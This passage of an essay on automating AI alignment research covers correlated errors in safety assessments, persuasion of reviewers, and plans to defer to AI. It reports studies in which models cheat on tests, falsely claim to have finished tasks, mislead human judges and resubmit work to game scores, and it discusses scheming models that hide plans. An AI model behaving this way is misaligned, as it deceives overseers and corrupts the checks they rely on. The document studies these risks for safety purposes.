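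Current practice divides the work differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

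In this arrangement people ask the questions and AI does the work, whereas under the proposals-only rule the AI may suggest questions and people interpret the answers. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. This is mildly reassuring about who sets the agenda, but an agent can suggest a new direction in one sentence, so the amount of text is a poor measure of influence.

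The agents also analyse experiments and communicate findings, and both kinds of work grew between January and August. OpenAI doesn't describe a rule that people must read the data before they read an agent's analysis. The person judging a result may therefore first see it through an AI's explanation, even though she makes the final decision. However, over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

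### The case against the rule

The most obvious drawback is the loss of useful analysis. In Kirgis and colleagues' detection project, a repeat of the experiment on a second model briefly seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. People who read only the data might have missed it. A laboratory can recover much of this benefit by letting the AI comment after people have recorded their conclusion, and requiring it to cite a specific line of code or data. People should then log whether they changed their minds and why. If they often change a right answer to a wrong one, the comments do more harm than good.

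The rule also slows research down. Chen and colleagues' agents made roughly 150 attempts per fault. If people spent 20 minutes specifying the analysis for each attempt and 20 reading the results, they would need 100 hours per fault, about twice as long as the longest automated run. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour, so its researchers could not read everything. It makes more sense to let agents explore freely and save the full procedure for the few results that people intend to rely on. Those results then need fresh experiments, because the exploration will have favoured methods that did well by chance.

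Evidence from registered reports is fairly reassuring for researchers who worry that fixing the analysis in advance discourages discovery. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. People can still explore the data after the planned analysis, provided they treat anything they find as an idea for another experiment.

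People can misread data without any help from an AI. The psychologists who produced 96% positive results had no AI persuading them. Withholding the agent's interpretation removes one source of error, but people's own hopes and blind spots can still mislead them, so two people should read the data separately before comparing conclusions. The rule also helps little when no feasible experiment would settle the question, as when people have to draw an overall conclusion about safety.

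Even an agent that never states a conclusion can shape the research agenda. It could propose a hundred sound experiments on sycophancy and none on whether models hide their abilities. The laboratory could interpret every result correctly and still learn nothing about the second risk, which is more serious. An agent might do this because it is scheming, or because earlier reviewers preferred experiments that gave clear answers. The laboratory could guard against this by setting aside part of its computing budget for experiments that people propose before they see the agent's list. If those experiments kept finding problems in areas the agent had ignored, people would know where the agent's suggestions were too narrow.

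## Which judgements remain, and how can they be protected from persuasion?

People who choose and interpret every experiment themselves still have to decide whether the next model is safe enough to use, and no single experiment settles that. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that this decision could go badly wrong even if none of the AI agents involved is scheming.

They imagine a chain of models, each of which helps people research the safety of its successor. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the successor is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the model after it. The argument has four premises:

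1. Researchers can measure alignment only through stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
2. Someone has to judge what the stand-ins show about the powerful model. This is a fuzzy task, and human judgement on it may be systematically wrong.
3. The assessment has to combine many results, which may all be wrong for the same reason.
4. A mistake may come to light only after the company has deployed the model, when it could be too late to correct.

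If all four hold, a company could deploy a misaligned model on the strength of research that looked excellent and survived extensive human checks.

The first premise is strongest for rare, catastrophic behaviour, since companies can measure everyday faults such as sycophancy in models that people already use. In the online discussion of the paper, an engineer who tests AI for physical machines argued that assessing even rare, catastrophic behaviour is not all guesswork, because engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests cover and have methods for finding kinds of situation they left out. The engineer conceded that good coverage doesn't show whether a test is relevant to alignment.

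The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Physicists could safely be wrong about the aether until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that revenue eventually shows whether capabilities research was any good. A misaligned model might misbehave in small ways first, in which case ordinary correction could work, but a scheming model would have a reason to avoid such early misbehaviour.

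### Are AI-made errors harder to spot?

Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research are likely to be harder to find. The evidence for these reasons is uneven.

Training on human approval creates optimisation pressure that removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the others. *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a re-analysis of experiments by Wen and colleagues that seemed to show this directly, found serious faults in their reading task. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model had no access to the story, so it could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being correct. After small improvements and bug fixes, the original result no longer held for the general reward model, the only version the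 re-analysis covered.

That was the version that had looked most like ordinary training, so the case for optimisation pressure is weaker than it first appeared. The programming task still supports it, as does the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which a model learned to fool an AI judge while its accuracy fell. Both suggest that the danger is greatest when plausible wrong answers can earn the same reward as right ones, which is largely true of fuzzy research tasks.

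AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, so the model taking the test could tell that it is being tested. A program can easily search for that mistake once someone has noticed it. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about subtler leaks, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small clues in its style.

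So far, though, many documented faults in research agents look familiar to anyone who has supervised students. Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up on ideas after weak tests and then generalised too far, and Chen and colleagues' agents resubmitted unchanged models to try to get a better score by chance. This is limited reassurance, since people can only document the faults they notice.

The third reason, that AI research is more correlated, has better evidence. Agents share weights, training data and training methods. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, even across companies, and nearly all of Chen and colleagues' methods against sycophancy used the same technique. Human researchers follow fashions too, but thousands of AI agents can be copies of the same model.

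A larger volume of results makes this worse, because reviewers have more errors to find, less time for each result and more possible links between results to check. But a laboratory can use the extra labour to repeat experiments. Repetition exposes scores that were due to luck, though not a mistaken assumption that every agent shares.

The last reason, which is speculative for now, is that solutions for superintelligent AI may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. A program may still be able to check such an argument, as Lean can check a long proof, so the difficulty arises only when no program can. It may also arise later than the other difficulties, because Carlsmith's intermediate goal only requires AIs that are about as good at research as top human experts.

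Bowkis and colleagues add that models already misreport their work, and seem to do so more on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These cases are easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible, but a laboratory won't usually know whether a research question can be answered.

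### Ten reassuring studies

An example from Bowkis and colleagues illustrates the third premise. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. The papers may report their experiments correctly and still mislead anyone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose researchers initially think there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each reassuring study halves those odds. Ten such studies, if independent, would divide the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. The odds would then be 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.02%.

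Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that all ten studies would then come out reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance that a scheming model produces ten reassuring results is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/2)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.101.

With independent studies, it was about 0.001. If a model that isn't scheming always produces reassuring results, the odds of scheming are now 0.25 × 0.101, or about 0.025, which is a probability of about 2.5%. That is about a hundred times the probability that the same ten results gave when the studies were independent.

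| Reassuring studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if a shared assumption may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

Ten more studies of the same kind would reduce the risk very little. A single study that also halves the odds, but doesn't depend on the shared theory, would reduce the risk from 2.5% to 1.2%. Testing the theory itself could help even more. If tests reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk after the ten existing studies would be about 0.3%.

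Someone has to estimate the 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and an agent can influence that estimate through persuasion. If it convinces reviewers that the theory is 99% certain when the right figure is 90%, it makes the estimated risk nine times smaller without running an experiment.

Dependencies between real research results are more complicated than this. Bowkis and colleagues note that results can depend on each other as a group even if no two of them are correlated. Results can also start to fail together. If a model learns to steer its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed mapping these dependencies with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how each piece of evidence depends on others. A diagram makes a shared assumption easier to see and dispute, but only if someone has thought to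 include it.

A reader of the paper compared this to the pricing of complex mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how likely loans were to default together using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Better calculations would not have fixed these estimates, because the data didn't show how loans performed when prices fell.

Another reader replied that people will trust AI research less. They will know that some of it is bad but not which parts, so they will stay close to their earlier beliefs, and millions of AI papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity rather than false confidence.

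Many careful readers will probably react like this, but a general discount doesn't correct for a shared assumption. Suppose a sceptical reader lets each study reduce the odds by a quarter instead of a half. After ten studies she estimates the risk at 1.4%, reasonably close to 2.5%. After twenty she is down to 0.08%, although the risk has hardly changed. She needs to discount the later studies much more heavily than the first few, which requires knowing what assumption they share.

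### When neither proof nor experiment decides

Carlsmith counts safety cases partly as conceptual research, because someone has to combine varied evidence into one assessment of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AIs that do research at the level of top human experts without major conceptual advances that no experiment can test. But he expects a safe superintelligence to require some advances of this kind.

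For example, a developer could try to make a model better at moral philosophy by having philosophers grade its arguments, but this rewards arguments that convince philosophers, whether or not the arguments are right. Even an AI that wants to help could then lead people to a mistaken view of what they ought to do, and no later measurement would reveal the mistake.

*Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* proposes a way round part of this problem. Some philosophical proofs start from premises that all seem reasonable and derive a conclusion that few people accept. A reader who has checked the proof knows that she must give up a premise or accept the conclusion, however well or badly the author writes. She still has to judge which to do, and that choice is often what people disagree about.

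The post reports a quick trial in which Claude wrote three such proofs. The first was somewhat interesting but reached an unsurprising result, and the second's conclusion followed directly from a definition. The third, which concerned alignment, showed that no AI agent could satisfy five reasonable-looking requirements for good behaviour, but it turned out to be a trivial case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. A commenter noticed that the first proof introduced an axiom it never used, and reported that models had been surprisingly bad at formal philosophy in general. The trial shows that even a valid proof needs a reader who can tell whether it is new or important, though three quick attempts don't show what a longer search with a better model could find.

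The same writer later sketched a training method that would make an AI good at being right but bad at persuading people of falsehoods. The AI would receive a penalty instead of a reward when a person approves a provably wrong argument. The writer is unsure whether this would lower or raise the overall risk and thinks it probably wouldn't work, partly because an AI might only pretend to be unpersuasive. The method also depends on questions with known answers. It might help with those questions, since Wen and colleagues' models misled people less after training on actual correctness, but it would help with philosophy only if what the AI learned carried over.

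Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy writer, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, giving about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The essay describes two routes. In the first, philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether the philosophers agree with their answers. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write.

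That is often true, but the essay concedes that skill may not lead to agreement, since the ideal follower of Kant might be as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian. If the grades also guide training, the first generation would learn to impress philosophers, and every later generation would inherit whatever had impressed them.

Carl Shulman suggested the second route. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask the best one the questions that nobody can check. This avoids grading the AIs by how persuasive their answers are. But the best way to forecast may not be the best way to do ethics, where a good reasoner with bad starting intuitions could stay wrong.

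In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that success on familiar questions will automatically carry over to unfamiliar ones. Philosophy often involves extending a concept from familiar cases to new ones, and there may be several consistent ways to do it. For instance, people broadly agree on what it means for a colleague to deceive them, but it is less clear whether a model deceives its users if it gives each of them a true but differently slanted answer. Researchers have to settle that question before they can run a benchmark for deception.

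If persuasive AI arguments become common, experts may also be less able to rely on their own sense that an argument is convincing. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that such arguments would undermine our justification for beliefs we form through argument. An expert can normally treat finding an argument convincing as some evidence that its conclusion is true. She loses that evidence if she learns that an AI could have convinced her either way, even though she has found no flaw in the argument. The safe response would be to stop changing her mind, but then good arguments wouldn't change it either.

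### Protecting the reader's own judgement

A laboratory can try to make its reviewers better judges. Bowkis and colleagues mention selecting and training reviewers carefully, building interfaces that point them to the important decisions, and structuring their discussions. They think these measures will probably be insufficient because human judgement is itself limited, and they list experiments on aids for reviewers as future work. The four procedures discussed here therefore count as untested for safety assessments, although other experiments give some idea of what to expect.

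The easiest protection is already part of the proposals-only rule, which has each reviewer record her own view before she reads the AI's. For a safety assessment, she would write down a probability, the assumptions she thinks the pieces of evidence share, and the chance that each assumption is false. Otherwise the first estimate she sees for the crucial 10% may be the agent's. In Carro and colleagues' debate experiment, combining separate verdicts made groups more accurate, and discussion afterwards didn't improve accuracy further, which suggests that independent first judgements are worth keeping. However, a reviewer who has recorded a wrong view may defend it against a correct AI.

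A reviewer who doubts an AI's answer should probably check it against the data or ask another person, rather than challenge the AI. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's answers. The harder they pushed, the harder the model defended its original answer, even when that answer was wrong.

A Delphi panel is a more formal way of keeping judgements separate. Experts answer a question privately, and a facilitator gives them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons. The experts then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. No one can sway the others by being senior or talking the most. But the facilitator's summary could itself sway them, so an agent whose work the panel is judging shouldn't write it.

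Panels help only when the members are right more often than not. If five reviewers err independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority will be right 84% of the time. On a question where a shared bias lowers each reviewer's accuracy to 30%, the majority will be right only 16% of the time. Agreement after several rounds would then make the wrong answer look better supported.

Reviewers could also read a neutral restatement of the AI's argument instead of the original. A colleague or a separate model would reduce the argument to a standard form: the claim, the evidence, the assumptions and what would count against it. If two sides disagree, their restatements would be the same length. In Liu and colleagues' study, style alone could sway judges. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when limited to human length and speed. Both results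 suggest that removing style and cutting length would make arguments less persuasive, but neither study tested restatement. A restatement can also omit an important qualification, and restating a false claim doesn't correct it.

The fourth procedure is meant to reduce the amount of research people have to check. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new outputs, chosen to be as informative as possible. A second agent would see only these outputs and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The accuracy of its predictions would indicate how good the condensed version is. People could then check a handful of results properly, and would have fewer links between results to work out.

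The score measures whether the condensed version is faithful to the research, not whether the research is right. If every paper relies on the same false theory, even a perfect condensation will reproduce their false conclusions. Condensing the research might still help, because a reviewer is more likely to notice the theory when reading five results than five thousand. Asking an agent to pick out the most important existing papers would be simpler, but people would then have to trust its choice.

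Useful tools for examining research may be harder to build than expected. In the discussion of the paper, one researcher described prototypes that display each project's hypothesis, let a reader repeat the experiment with one click, and show which projects share a dataset or an assumption. None had yet been useful enough to replace the researcher's usual way of working.

A laboratory can test all four on questions whose answers it knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that a specialist can judge but a non-specialist can't, and research problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff. They also suggest having an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while reviewers with AI assistance look for them. Giving a safeguard to only some reviewers would show whether they accept fewer false conclusions, but not whether the safeguard still works on arguments that no specialist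 can judge.

### Trusting the AI instead of its work

The rival approach is to establish that an AI is trustworthy and then rely on it where nobody can check its work. Carlsmith argues that evidence about the AI itself matters more as checks on its work get weaker, and that those checks may fail completely on some questions. He would gather this evidence by studying how an AI's behaviour generalises and by examining its internal workings.

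He raises the possibility of training an AI to imitate an excellent researcher, Bob, so closely that people can expect it to act like Bob even on questions they cannot judge. He considers it very much an open question whether this would work, but researchers can study it experimentally, and automated researchers could do much of that work.

Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) gives a more detailed plan. Developers would ask an AI to research questions on which its graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. The graders would assess how the AI changes its mind in response to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Several AIs, trained in slightly different ways, would form a panel to advise on questions such as whether to deploy a model.

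Before relying on the panel, developers would test it on past research. For example, they could withhold everything written after 2020 and see whether the AIs discover the main alignment results of the next five years. In Clymer's view, developers should defer to the AIs if the AIs reach better conclusions than the developers would without them, even if the advice is imperfect. This is a fair standard, because we already rely on human researchers, who also have biases.

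Clymer says the plan fails if the AIs are seriously misaligned, for instance if they seek the truth only as long as doing so earns them approval. Developers would have to rule this out first. The plan also relies on the AIs to monitor one another and preserve their honesty as their work becomes more complex.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, commented on Clymer's earlier post, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* He asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could be justified in trusting an AI to give them good ones. He imagined a foundation that believes advanced AI is decades away and trains an AI only on the foundation's own judgements. Whenever the foundation holds an essay contest on what it has got wrong, the judges give the prize to someone who reassures them. It is hard to see how training on those judgements could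 produce an AI that tells the foundation it is mistaken.

Clymer replied that people could extend trust in small steps. An AI that faithfully simulates an expert working for three months would help create one that simulates six months of work, which would help create one that simulates twelve, and so on. Each AI would only have to check that a slightly more capable successor wasn't faking its good behaviour.

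Eight doublings turn three months into 64 years. If each step has a 95% chance of preserving honesty, and no later step repairs a failure, the chance that all eight succeed is about 66%. Clymer expects the AIs to look for such failures and fix them, which would improve the odds, but only if they are still honest enough to try. He later said this scheme was an illustration and probably far from the best method. He expects developers to train mostly on tasks with known answers and to add some training on harder tasks at the end.

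His critics then asked why good performance on checkable tasks should carry over to uncheckable ones. Clymer answered that people can see whether an AI updates on new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people would. But then someone has to judge what counts as reasonable, and an AI that wants approval has an incentive to appear reasonable.

Looking for signs of scheming raises a similar problem. If developers find an AI planning to deceive them and train it until the signs disappear, they may have removed the plan or only taught the AI to hide it. Clymer suggested using one detection method in training and a different one to check the result. This is better than using the same method for both, but people must still judge whether the second method would detect a hidden plan.

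Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about generalisation. Suppose developers train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design better ones. They can measure how accurate its predictions are, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, accurate predictions are weak evidence that the AI can design tests that do. Developers can't directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task whose results they can't evaluate. They would need either a theory that predicts generalisation well enough or a better way to evaluate the task.

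Trust in the AI therefore doesn't remove the need for human judgement, but it may give people easier questions to judge. Whether an AI has accurately forecast the results of 200 experiments has a clearer answer than whether its safety case is sound. The weak point is the inference from accurate forecasts to a sound safety case, and an AI can argue for that inference.

Laboratories might be able to postpone the choice. One participant in the discussion of Clymer's plan guessed that AIs able to do a week of routine machine-learning work, without having any interesting ideas, could speed up safety research five to ten times if they were cheap and fast enough. People could check most of that work and wouldn't have to defer to the AI's opinions. Another participant objected that too little alignment research is routine for that. Even if the AI's share takes no time, a fivefold speed-up requires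 AI to take over at least 80% of the work, and a tenfold one at least 90%. If the rest is mainly deciding what the results mean, the people who do it will limit how fast the research goes, and they will face growing pressure to accept the AI's interpretation without checking it.
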